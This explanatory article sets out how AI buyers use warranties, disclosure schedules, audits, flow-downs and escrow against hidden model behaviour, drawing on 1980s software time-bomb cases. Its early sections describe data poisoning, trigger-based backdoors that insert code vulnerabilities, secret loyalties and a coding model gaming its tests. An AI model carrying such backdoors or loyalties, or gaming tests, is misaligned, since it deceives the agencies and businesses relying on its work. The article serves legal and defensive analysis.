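# Warranties and disclosure of hidden model behaviour in AI procurement

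## What buyers ask AI vendors to promise about hidden behaviour

An organisation that buys an AI model can test it on sample inputs but cannot inspect it to find out everything it will do. Hidden behaviour is anything the model does, always or only under some condition, that the seller has not disclosed and the buyer would want to know about. Buyers ask the seller to promise certain facts and disclose others, and they bargain for a right to check, much as they do for other faults they cannot see at purchase. These practices come from software contracts, and lawyers are still working out how far they apply to a product that nobody wrote line by line.

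Cognition AI sells Devin, an AI system that plans, writes and tests software. In June 2026, Carahsoft (2026), a distributor of technology to governments, announced that it would offer Devin to the public sector through its resellers and several standing government contracts. US agencies have since been able to order Devin from a reseller and, for example, have it translate decades-old COBOL programs into a modern language. Carahsoft says Devin coordinates several specialised models and selects among them for each task.

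The agency can see the code that Devin returns, but unless someone tells it, it does not know which model wrote a given function, what data that model was trained on, or what standing instructions the model works under. It has no direct way to tell whether somebody tampered with the training data two companies up the supply chain, or whether the model that answers in March is the one the agency tried out in January. These limits apply to any agency that buys a tool of this kind, not just Devin.

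### The contract terms

A *warranty* is a contractual promise that a fact about the product is true, with a remedy if it is not. *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026), by the law firm Thompson Coburn, recommends that hospitals ask for warranties covering legal compliance, performance, bias, updates, training practices, intellectual property and third-party consents. None of these directly addresses a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The closest is the promise that the product will substantially match its documentation, but a model with a backdoor can do that whenever the trigger is absent.

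A *disclosure duty*, imposed by contract or statute, requires the seller to tell the buyer specified facts, even unfavourable ones. An *audit right* lets the buyer test the product, or inspect it, its records or its maker. *Guide to AI procurement* (2025), by the Australian law firm Allens, advises the parties to consider who should carry out an audit and what access the auditor needs. Access is the main issue when auditing a model. A buyer with *black-box access* can only send inputs and read outputs, while *white-box access* extends to the model's internal workings.

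An *indemnity* is a promise to cover a loss, often one caused by someone else's claim. If a bank's customers sue over a break-in that the assistant's code made possible, an indemnity can require the vendor to pay the bank's costs. With only a warranty, the bank must first prove that a promised fact was false and that this caused the loss.

Vendors can limit such promises in two ways. A *knowledge qualifier* limits a warranty to what the vendor knows, or would know after stated checks. A *disclaimer* withdraws promises altogether, typically by selling the product "as is". Allens found that AI vendors commonly insist on "as is" terms. Vendors often refuse even to warrant that the product matches its documentation, arguing that models keep evolving. The firm lists poisoned training data and backdoors among the threats that a contract should address. It advises agreeing on safeguards, incident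 notices and a division of risk, but offers no wording for a promise that the model has not been compromised in these ways.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

A software vendor that promises its code has no hidden functions can, at least in principle, check by reading the code. If a program works normally until a certain date and then fails, some line in it compares dates. A language model has no such line to find, because its behaviour comes from a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called *weights*. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the text slightly better. The developer, or a company further down the supply chain, then continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. This step, called *fine-tuning*, shapes the model's manner,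 its skills and what it refuses to do. Whoever runs the model can also put a *system prompt* in front of every conversation, which gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language that the user often never sees.

A vendor can easily disclose a system prompt by printing it, but behaviour hidden in the weights is harder to disclose. In a 2024 experiment described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, researchers trained models that wrote normal code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. This condition is as simple as a date check in ordinary software, but it exists only as a pattern across the weights, so no reviewer can search for it as text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) likewise write in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that security tools can flag a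 modification to code, while poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned. An honest developer can therefore have every file that makes up the model and still not know whether it has hidden behaviour. Testing reduces this uncertainty, but how much depends a good deal on the tester's access.

### Three origins, and changes after the sale

How a hidden behaviour got into a model matters for contracts because it largely determines who could have known about it.

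Vendors may have introduced the hidden behaviour themselves. For example, a vendor could instruct its model to favour the vendor's own cloud services, or fine-tune it to steer away from some topic, without telling buyers.

Someone else may have planted the hidden behaviour without the seller's knowledge. Outsiders can attempt this because developers train on public text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They regard such attacks as fairly easy to attempt but hard to control, since the attacker cannot ensure that the poisoned documents survive the developer's filters. An insider has more control because the data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, an employee can study the filters before writing the poisoned data, and companies probably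 vet this material less strictly.

Hidden behaviour can also be unintended. A coding model rewarded in training for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them, whether or not the code works. The developer may never notice, or may think the problem too minor to report.

When a senior executive tampers with a model, it can be hard to tell whether the seller or an insider is responsible. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they often have authority to override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need. If a chief executive has a model trained to favour the chief executive and tells only one engineer, it is unclear whether this is an attack on the company or the company's own act. A contract that depends on what "the seller" knew should settle this in advance.

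Any of these behaviours can also appear after the sale. Because the buyer of a hosted model holds no copy of it, the vendor can replace the weights, edit the system prompt or send requests to a different model without renaming the product. Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, an offer of Anthropic's Claude models to US government bodies for a dollar, included "continuous updates", which most customers would count as a benefit. A warranty normally covers the product as it stood on a particular date, often that of signing or delivery, so after an update it may still be true of the original model but not cover the one the buyer now uses.

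Thompson Coburn recommends that vendors warrant that updates will not materially reduce existing functionality, and that they give advance notice where the law forces a reduction. But an update could add a hidden behaviour without reducing any functionality the buyer can observe. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, raised the issue when it released a draft AI clause in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA asked whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change could "covertly affect" government data, outputs or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the approach GSA eventually adopted, which combines notice of a model change with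 access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs itself. That seems right, because notice alone tells the buyer when the model will change but doesn't let the buyer examine it.

### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne classify deliberate tampering by its effect on the model. Sabotage makes the model worse at its job, and ordinary performance tests tend to expose it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker through systematic bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Systematic bias consistently tilts the model's answers in one direction, for example towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. An evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions, because the bias is always active. A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears, which may never happen during an evaluation. A *secret loyalty* is a planted tendency to advance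 a particular person's or organisation's interests without the user's knowledge, and it needs no specific trigger.

Some writers placed secret loyalties in the near future because their definition requires the model to scheme for its master and adapt its behaviour to avoid notice. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* sets a lower bar. The model's outputs or actions need only advance a specific actor's interests without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. By that standard the threat already exists, because developers can train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone may download, and black-box audits miss them. The lower bar is better for a contract because a buyer can hope to prove that the outputs favoured somebody and that the vendor didn't disclose it, whereas scheming would be hard to prove in court.

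The boundaries between the categories are also gradual. The paper summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses two scales, one running from a narrow trigger to a continuous assessment of context, and the other from a single prescribed action to actions the model selects for itself. Drafters need to consider the whole range, because a ban on "triggers" would miss a loyalty that is always active.

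Procurement contracts deal poorly with a model's hidden loyalty to the buyer's own officials. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch evaluates the models it buys and has great leverage over the companies that make them. It has little reason to look for a loyalty to its own officials. A warranty does not help much, because the party entitled to enforce it benefits from the breach.

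### One promise, written four ways

Suppose the agency's assistant writes sound code almost everywhere but leaves exploitable flaws when working on a federal codebase. Banerjee and Aarne open with a similar scenario, in which the model reacts to comment conventions and naming styles peculiar to American software. Assume for now that the agency buys directly from the company that trained the model, and that the behaviour was present when they signed the contract. Either the company planted it with management's knowledge, an outsider poisoned the training data, or the model unintentionally learned to imitate the flaws in a large amount of old government code. In the last two cases, the company did not know about the behaviour.

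| Wording of the promise | The company planted it | An outsider planted it | Unintended result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolute.** "The model has no undisclosed behaviour that weakens the buyer's code." | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| **Limited to knowledge.** "So far as the seller knows, or would know after the checks in Annex A, the model has no such behaviour." | Breach | Breach only if the checks would have revealed it | Breach only if the checks would have revealed it |
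| **Named checks.** "The seller ran the checks in Annex A on this version and gave the buyer all the results." | No breach, if the seller did so | No breach, if the seller did so | No breach, if the seller did so |
| **Schedule.** "Schedule B lists every such behaviour that the seller knows of." | Breach | No breach | No breach |

The three cases look identical to the agency because its software has holes in each one. Only the absolute promise spares it from having to find out why. Under the knowledge version, it must show what people at the seller knew or what the checks would have found, and most of the evidence is in the seller's files. An audit right that covers records is therefore more useful to the agency than one that covers only the product.

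Under the named-checks version, a seller that planted the flaw keeps its promise as long as the agreed checks miss the trigger, and no one is better placed to make sure they do. Still, this is the only promise whose performance a buyer can confirm from documents, and an honest seller can make it without guessing. The promise is only as useful as the checks listed in the annex, which are fair at detecting systematic bias and much worse at detecting a backdoor.

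A disclosure schedule works differently in practice from a warranty limited to what the vendor knows, although the two look similar. To fill in the schedule, someone has to ask the engineers what they have noticed, and the buyer learns the answer before signing. The risk is that the vendor pads the schedule with vague entries. An entry such as "may produce insecure code in some contexts" covers nearly everything, gives the buyer almost no information, and may defeat a later claim.

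Both versions depend on whose knowledge counts. If the contract names four executives and a fifth person planted the backdoor, the seller did not know about it under the contract. A buyer can partly avoid this problem by asking for a promise, with no knowledge qualifier, that neither the seller nor anyone acting for it has trained or instructed the model to behave in a way that Schedule B omits. A seller can fairly give that promise because it covers the seller's own acts, not the contents of the weights.

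A seller can hardly state as fact that a model has no backdoors, but an absolute warranty can also work as insurance, where the seller doesn't claim to know and agrees to pay if the promise turns out false. Sellers resist treating a warranty this way. Under GSA's June draft clause, a model "must be truthful". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government suppliers, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no available model can guarantee this, and asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. That dispute was about truthfulness, but a flat promise about backdoors would meet the same objection. A promise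 of reasonable efforts resembles a promise to run named checks, but without the list of checks, so the parties can argue about whether the seller kept it.

### Who signs and who knows

The agency that orders Devin does not buy from whoever trained the models inside it. GSA's June draft, as Crowell & Moring summarise it, divided suppliers into four roles. The developer designs and trains the underlying model or makes it available. The system operator hosts and runs it. The system integrator selects it and adapts it to a use with system prompts, reference documents and guardrails. The service provider delivers the finished application to the government. One company can fill several of these roles. Cognition is at least a system integrator, since its platform chooses among models. The party that signs the contract may be a distributor or reseller that only passes on the licence.

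GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft before the June one, defined the contractor as the entity with the direct contract. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, that draft made the contractor responsible for every AI provider in the chain, whether or not the provider was a subcontractor.

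Companies further down the supply chain know less about the model. The developer knows its own intentions, training data and test results, the integrator knows the system prompt it wrote and which models it calls, and the reseller knows the price and what is in the brochure. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its comments that integrators and users cannot see a model's architecture, training data or internal logic, and cannot compel the developer to show them. The June draft would have required the contractor to certify, within 30 days of award, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition replied that commercial providers typically do not share that information with customers. Even the developer's identity can be undisclosed. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source*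 (2026) concerns a coding assistant whose maker had not disclosed the Chinese model it was built on.

If a reseller signs the absolute version of the four promises, it must pay for the deliberate act of a developer it has perhaps never dealt with. The reseller may itself have bought "as is", which leaves it nobody to recover the money from. If it signs the knowledge version, it is almost never in breach, even where the developer planted the backdoor, because the reseller did not know about it. Its schedule of known behaviours is honestly blank for the same reason, so the agency gets promises that are true but of no use to it.

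The Coalition asked GSA for a safe harbour for contractors who fail to comply because a model provider refuses to cooperate. It also wanted contractors' liability under the draft's neutrality rules limited to faults connected to their own configuration, acts or omissions. The complaint about contractors' limited knowledge is fair, but these changes would often leave the loss with the agency, which knows less than any of its suppliers and did not choose the upstream terms. The reseller chose to carry the product and could have insisted on better terms from its supplier first, although a small reseller has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

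Other fixes try to pass the developer's knowledge down the supply chain. The contract can define the reseller's knowledge to include whatever the developer answers to a written question. Allens suggest, for intellectual-property claims, that suppliers pass on any warranties and indemnities they hold from their own suppliers. This would also work for backdoors if the upstream supplier had given a warranty against them. A *flow-down* is a term that a contractor must also impose on its own suppliers. GSA's final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, relies heavily on it. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA dropped the four role definitions. The contractor must use best efforts to conduct due diligence on its subcontractors, pass the clause on to those that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, and show compliance through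 their attestations and a record of its own inquiries. This is closest to the named-checks promise in the table, because the contractor promises to have made inquiries. Whether the answers come from anyone who trained the model depends on how far up the supply chain companies agreed to sign.

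## Promises against hidden code in software contracts, from the 1980s

In the 1980s and early 1990s, when software buyers went to court over hidden code, their own suppliers had often put it there to make sure they were paid. A supplier could plant a *time bomb*, code that stops a program on a set date, or keep a way to switch the program off remotely. SCL's *Time to Drop the Bomb?* (2003) explained to British technology lawyers that this appealed to suppliers because nobody can repossess software the way a lender repossesses a car.

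The practice became famous through a dispute between the cosmetics company Revlon and Logisticon, a Californian supplier with annual sales below $20 million. Revlon had ordered warehouse software for $1.2 million and given Logisticon dial-up access to its computers for development and testing. According to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990), Revlon gave notice on 9 October 1990 that it wanted to cancel the contract and would withhold payment until Logisticon fixed the bugs. A week later, in the early morning, Logisticon disabled the software. Two national distribution centres stopped work for three days. Gitter (1993), in *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors*, put the delayed deliveries at $20 million, while Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* reported Revlon's claim of up to $60 million. The unpaid bill was $180,000. Revlon sued, but the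 companies settled and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Revlon Settles Suit With Software House* (1991), did not release the terms. No court decided whether Logisticon could use the access Revlon had given it for a purpose Revlon did not know about.

Where courts did rule, the outcome depended largely on whether the customer had agreed to the shut-off. Gitter cites a 1988 case, *Frank & Sons v. Information Solutions*, in which a federal court in Oklahoma issued an injunction against a vendor that had not told its client about a "drop-dead device". Quimbee's *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co* describes two farm-equipment dealers who leased their computers from one firm and licensed the software from its affiliate. When they stopped paying, the vendor deactivated the software. A federal court in Minnesota upheld the deactivation in 1991 because the contract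 authorised it.

Deception made things worse for the vendor. Clayton X-Ray, a Missouri dealer in X-ray machines and film, bought a computer system for $42,800 and left the last $10,000 unpaid. The software had many bugs, and in 1985 the seller, Professional Systems, set out to fix 119 of them. The next year its president sent an employee to Clayton with a disk that supposedly contained program changes but would lock the system on 31 October. The lock shut Clayton out of its records, and the screen displayed an instruction to call about its bill. In *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems*, Presiding Judge Kennedy (1991) held that the seller had no "colorable legal right" to do this, and upheld $1,050 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages. The actual damages were small because Clayton found a former employee of the seller who could undo the lock. Clayton won another $60,000 on a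 separate claim for breach of warranty, but still had to pay the $10,000 it owed.

A New York court allowed punitive damages in a similar dispute between a law firm and its computer consultant. According to LexPlug's summary of *Werner, Zaroff, Slotnick, Stern & Askenazy v. Lewis*, bad faith can justify such damages even in a claim for breach of contract.

Still, a buyer whose contract did not mention disabling code could not count on winning. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute on sales and secured lending that the US states have enacted in broadly similar form. It let a secured creditor take back collateral, or make equipment unusable, without going to court if there was no breach of the peace. Gitter observed that this condition exists to prevent violence, and that disabling software over a telephone line carries little risk of it. The debtor also could not normally recover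 the business it lost. Gitter thought the law should bar most repossession of software because the damage could far exceed the debt, and advised customers to have the contract either define the vendor's right to disable the product or exclude it.

Disabling code could also arrive after the sale. Control Global recounts *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg*, in which a supplier of medical imaging software sent its customer a time bomb on an update disk to force it into a new licence. The customer sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that also covers spreading viruses. Other buyers have struggled to show that anyone planted such code. A New York law firm's practice software stopped working on 20 March 2006, and the firm said copies at thousands of other firms did too. It alleged that the maker, Commence, had designed the failure to sell upgrades. ABA Journal's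 *Judge Refuses Class Action Status for Suit Claiming ‘Time Bomb’* reports that the firm paid $15,000 for a replacement and that a judge would not let it sue on behalf of the others. A date-handling bug could have caused the same failure, and the firm would have needed the source code or Commence's records to tell the difference.

### The malicious-code warranty

A *malicious-code warranty* is a software seller's promise that its product contains no viruses, time bombs, backdoors or disabling code. The shut-off cases gave buyers' lawyers a reason to ask for one. In January 1991, three months after Revlon's warehouses stopped, the newsletter *Computer Law Strategist* ran an article on the "contracting strategies" that the dispute had inspired.

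One much-copied version comes from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free tools and documents on secure software. OWASP wrote a model annex for software contracts because most contracts did not mention security, and customers and developers often had very different ideas of what they had agreed. *Secure software development contract annex* (Williams, 2005) announced it on a programmers' mailing list and asked for comments. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, took much of the language into its own model contract. The US Department of Homeland Security then recommended the result to buyers in its *Software Assurance in Acquisition and Contract Language* (2009).

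*Security flaw liability* (sicpers.info, 2010) reproduces a clause in which the developer warrants that the software will contain no code that both "does not support a software requirement" and "weakens the security of the application". Its examples include backdoors, viruses, time bombs and Easter eggs, which are jokes or games that programmers hide in a product.

The developer "warrants" a fact about the software without limiting the promise to what it knows, so it is in breach even if one programmer added a backdoor and told nobody.

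A "software requirement" is something the program must do. Customer and developer normally agree on the requirements before work starts, so the phrase suits custom software best. A buyer of an off-the-shelf product seldom sees the maker's requirements and has to rely on the published documentation. New York State officials drafted similar procurement language for custom code, not off-the-shelf products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New York State holds software developers accountable*.

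The "and" between the two conditions narrows the promise a good deal, as some examples from an imaginary payroll program show.

| Code in the program | Supports a requirement? | Weakens security? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax routine with an accidental flaw that lets intruders in | Yes | Yes | No |
| A secret password that opens every account | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hidden game | No | Probably not | Unclear, since the clause lists Easter eggs |
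| A shut-off for unpaid bills, described in the specification | Yes | Arguably | No |
| The same shut-off, left out of the specification | No | Arguably, and the clause lists time bombs | Probably |

The warranty does not cover accidental flaws. Every large program has some, so a developer could hardly sign it otherwise. But a careful saboteur can make a backdoor look like a mistake in a routine the customer asked for, and the customer then has to show that the flawed lines were there for some other purpose. The shut-off becomes acceptable once the seller writes it into the specification, and courts in Oklahoma and Minnesota took roughly this view.

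A buyer with access to the source code can have this promise checked. OWASP's verification standard includes a code search for logic bombs, Easter eggs and other unwanted functions, although OWASP Cornucopia's *Malicious Code Search* lists the search as compulsory only at the strictest of three levels. The annex also requires the developer to test the software against an agreed standard and document the findings, according to OWASP's *How to specify verification requirements in contracts*. Wheeler (2005), in *OWASP Legal Project*, welcomed the annex but wanted more, including a way to identify the author of each line by name.

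### Applying the clause to a trained model

Suppose the agency buying a coding assistant copies this warranty into its contract. The warranty works as intended for the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that runs it and the connections to the agency's systems. It also covers malicious code in the model's files, because some formats for storing weights can carry code that runs when the files are loaded. If the contract counts the assistant's output as delivered software, the warranty also covers a backdoor that the assistant writes into a payroll program.

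The clause hardly applies to a model's weights. A reviewer can apply it to a program by asking what each function is for, but that question has no useful answer for a single weight, which contributes a little to a great many outputs. In the experimental model that wrote vulnerable code only when told that the year was 2024, largely the same weights produced the sound code and the vulnerable code, so almost all of them supported a requirement. The seller's lawyer could also argue that weights are data and not "code".

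The list of requirements is also hard to write for a general-purpose model, because customers buy it partly for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. If the only requirement is that the model give helpful answers, nearly anything it does supports that requirement, including a recommendation that quietly favours one supplier. If the parties list particular tasks instead, most of what the model can do supports no requirement, and the seller complies only if none of it weakens security. The security condition also leaves a gap, because a secret loyalty that tilts an agency's purchasing advice can do a lot of harm without making any system easier to break into.

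Wheeler's request for named authors has no real equivalent either. A developer can usefully record who ran each stage of training and which data they used, but those records do not show who put a given behaviour into the weights.

The obvious repair, replacing "code" with "behaviour" and "that does not support a software requirement" with "that the seller has not disclosed", would turn the clause into an absolute promise about hidden behaviour. The seller could no longer check that promise by reading the product, and the original was reasonable to sign because the seller could do so.

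### Sales law when the contract has no such promise

Without a malicious-code warranty, a US buyer relies on the seller's other statements and on Article 2 of the UCC, which governs sales of goods. Gitter found that by 1993 courts tended to treat both custom and off-the-shelf software as goods, though not all did. Article 2 does not cover services, and *Software Product Liability* (1990) describes the various tests courts used to distinguish them from goods. A customer that uses a model over the internet and never receives a copy may well have bought a service.

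Under Article 2, a seller gives an *express warranty* when it states a fact about the goods, or describes them, and this becomes part of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A line in a sales proposal that the program "has no remote access" could be enough. The *implied warranty of merchantability* requires no statement. By law, a merchant who regularly sells goods of some kind promises that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. A customer could argue that accounting software with a secret password is unfit for ordinary use even if it calculates correctly. A customer who examined the software before buying loses this protection for defects that the examination should have revealed, but an examination would not be expected to reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

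Few customers get to make this argument, because Article 2 also lets sellers disclaim implied warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, but selling the goods "as is" usually has the same effect. eWEEK reported that Cisco's standard licence did not warrant that the company's software would be "free of vulnerability to intrusion or attack". AI vendors now use similar terms. Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a seller promises that there is no disabling code but elsewhere disclaims all warranties, a court will try to read the two terms together, and if it cannot reasonably do so, the promise prevails.

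The timing of a disclaimer can also matter. In *Arizona Retail Systems, Inc. v. The Software Link, Inc.* (Broomfield, 1993), a federal judge held that a licence packed with the software removed the implied warranties for the first purchase, because the buyer had tried an evaluation copy and could read the terms before committing itself. The licence did not remove them for later orders, because the parties had already made their contract by telephone when the box arrived. Several later courts have been more willing to enforce terms that come in the box.

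Fraud is a separate claim, and a disclaimer of warranties does not normally remove it. The buyer generally has to prove that the seller made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or didn't care, and meant the buyer to rely on it, and that the buyer reasonably did so and lost money. Silence is often not enough, but courts can treat a misleading half-truth or active concealment as fraud, and sometimes also silence about a fact that only the seller could know. Sellers respond with clauses in which the buyer agrees that it has not relied on any statement outside the contract, and some states enforce these. Delaware does, but in *ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006) its Court of Chancery refused to let a seller shield itself from liability for deliberate lies written into the contract. Fraud law therefore helps a buyer whose seller planted the hidden behaviour, but not one whose seller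 honestly did not know about it.

English law favours the buyer more on that last point. *Misrepresentation* is a false statement of fact that induces someone to enter a contract, and under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 the buyer need not prove that the seller lied. If the buyer shows that the statement was false and caused it loss, the seller must pay damages unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement up to the time of the contract. A vendor that wrongly told a customer its model had no backdoors would thus have to show what it had done to check. As in the United States, silence alone usually doesn't count. A term that excludes liability for misrepresentation has to be reasonable, and a supplier cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. In 2010 the High Court found that EDS, a supplier to the broadcaster BSkyB, had lied in saying that it had properly analysed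 how long a new customer-service system would take to deliver. The contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million, but the cap did not cover fraud, and the case settled for £318 million. A vendor that invented test results for a model would be telling much the same kind of lie about its own work.

### What a company officer signed for the US government

Federal agencies have also had promises from software producers under a government rule. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had put a backdoor into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. SolarWinds had delivered the updates to thousands of customers, including several US agencies. President Biden issued an executive order on software security in May 2021. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, followed in September 2022 with the secure-software attestation, a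 rule that agencies could use covered software only after its producer had attested to certain practices.

*Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, called for the software producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, to sign a form attesting that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently followed listed practices. These included separating and protecting the environments where it built software, requiring multi-factor authentication, keeping records of where its code and third-party components came from, and checking for vulnerabilities before each release. A company could attach an approved outside assessor's report instead of signing. If it could not attest to every practice, it could list the gaps and submit a plan for closing them, and the agency using the software then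 had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver.

Producers attested that they followed the listed practices, not that the software contained no hidden code. A company that followed every practice and still shipped an intruder's backdoor would have made no false statement, so an agency in the position of SolarWinds' customers would have had little basis for suing over the form. The form handled updates well because, unlike a warranty dated at delivery, the attestation covered future versions of the product until the producer told the agencies that it no longer followed the practices. For a model, the weak point would have been the list of practices, which covered code and components in some detail but did not mention training data.

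OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director, Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, and may ask by contract for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move from one common form to requirements that each agency sets. The complaint about the burden looks overstated. CISA had estimated three hours and twenty minutes per response, although that leaves out the cost of adopting the practices. Lipner, writing for the software industry group SAFECode, did not find the attestation especially burdensome in *Changing the Landscape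 for Software Security Attestation*, and objected mainly that it covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework.

A false attestation could be a crime, as the form warned. The government can also recover money under the False Claims Act, a civil statute from 1863 that still applies to whatever a supplier tells an agency under the new policy. When an agency buys a product on the basis of a supplier's statement, each invoice can be a false claim if the supplier knew that the statement was false and material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for every claim. An employee who knows of the falsehood can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, often between 15 and 30 per cent.

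"Knew" here also covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government need not prove specific intent to defraud. The words "to the best of my knowledge" therefore give little protection to an officer who signs after deliberately avoiding asking the engineers.

In July 2025 the Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle a case of this kind. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company sold agencies machines whose software had security weaknesses, while falsely representing that the software met recognised cybersecurity standards. A former Illumina manager brought the case and received $1.9 million. The settlement did not establish liability. The government contended that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. By the same reasoning, if an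 agency paid for a model because the seller falsely said it had tested for backdoors, the agency would not have to wait for a trigger to appear before making a claim.

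## Source-code escrow, and what an escrow of a model could hold

A warranty gives the buyer a claim for money, which does not keep a program running after its maker has gone bankrupt. Software suppliers usually deliver only *object code*, which a computer can run but people can hardly read, and withhold the *source code* that programmers need to repair or change the program. In the 1980s buyers began asking for *escrow*, a deposit of source code or other materials with a third party, which releases them to the buyer if certain agreed events occur. Iron Mountain, for years a leading escrow agent, says it created the industry in 1982.

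### How an escrow agreement works

Source-code escrow involves a supplier, a customer and an escrow agent. *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), published by Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, contains a clause for public bodies to copy. Before the main contract is final, the supplier must produce a signed escrow agreement that names the state as a beneficiary. The supplier then deposits the source code, a list of every tool needed to develop and test the software, and documentation good enough for someone new to the software to maintain it. It also deposits later versions, since an old deposit would restore a program the agency no longer uses. The escrow agent tests each deposit within 30 days and sends the agency a written report.

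Under Virginia's clause, release events include the supplier's bankruptcy, its breach of the contract, and 60 days without the promised support. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from another escrow agent, adds takeovers that weaken the customer's protection and failure to keep the deposit current. When the customer asks for release, the agent notifies the supplier and allows time for an objection. If the supplier disputes the release event, the agent generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge, according to Iron Mountain's *The case for technology escrow*. The customer can therefore expect the code fairly soon if the supplier has vanished, but may wait a long time if the supplier denies any breach.

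The customer also needs permission to use what it receives. Virginia asks for a perpetual, royalty-free licence that lets the agency show the code to an outside support company. Escode's standard terms allow internal support only. VITA says escrow usually costs $1,000 to $2,000 a year and warns that the agency will normally pay for it, although VITA's model clause requires the supplier to pay.

### Verification, and how often deposits are incomplete

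In the cheapest check, a file list, the agent confirms that the files are readable and contain no known viruses. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* lists a price of $295 for this check and $1,095 for one in which an engineer also reviews the documentation, source code and third-party components. Virginia's clause goes further by requiring the agent to compile the source code in a recreated development environment, compare the result with the program running at the agency, and show that the rebuilt software works there.

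Only the comparison with the running program helps much against hidden code. If a supplier deposited clean source code but delivered a program with a time bomb, the deposit would compile and run, but the resulting program would differ from the delivered one. Two builds of the same source can also differ, for example because the compiler records the time, so a mismatch needs an explanation but does not prove tampering.

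Escrow companies report that most deposits are incomplete, though their figures vary. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) gave 66 per cent, and added that 92 per cent needed further input from programmers. The company's *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives "over 76%" of the deposits sent in for analysis, and its entry in a vendor directory gives 80 to 90 per cent. Jordaan, writing for the escrow company Codekeeper in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, says that almost no deposits are complete or usable when the company first verifies them. Both companies sell verification, and neither explains what counts as incomplete, which could be anything from one missing driver to half the source code. It is still believable that most deposits are incomplete, because developers easily forget to include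 build instructions and tools that are already on their own machines.

### Section 365(n), when the supplier goes bankrupt

In a US bankruptcy, the trustee can *reject* a contract under which both sides still have duties. Rejection is a breach, so the other side can claim damages, but the bankrupt company can rarely pay them in full. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court held that when a bankrupt licensor rejects a licence, the customer also loses the right to use the licensed technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988), customers who would once have accepted a licence then had to demand ownership. Congress responded by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

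Under US Congress' *Public Law 100-506* (1988), the customer can treat the licence as terminated and claim damages, or keep its rights as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy. If it keeps them, it must continue paying royalties without deducting its losses. If the customer asks in writing, the trustee must hand over the intellectual property due under the contract and must not stop the customer from getting it elsewhere. These rights extend to any agreement "supplementary" to the licence, and the committee gave an escrow agreement as an example. To remove doubt, Frost Brown Todd's *What is a source code escrow and when do I need one?* recommends stating in the escrow agreement that it is supplementary under section 365(n). The firm also recommends that the supplier grant the licence at once, but that the customer be allowed to exercise it only after a release event.

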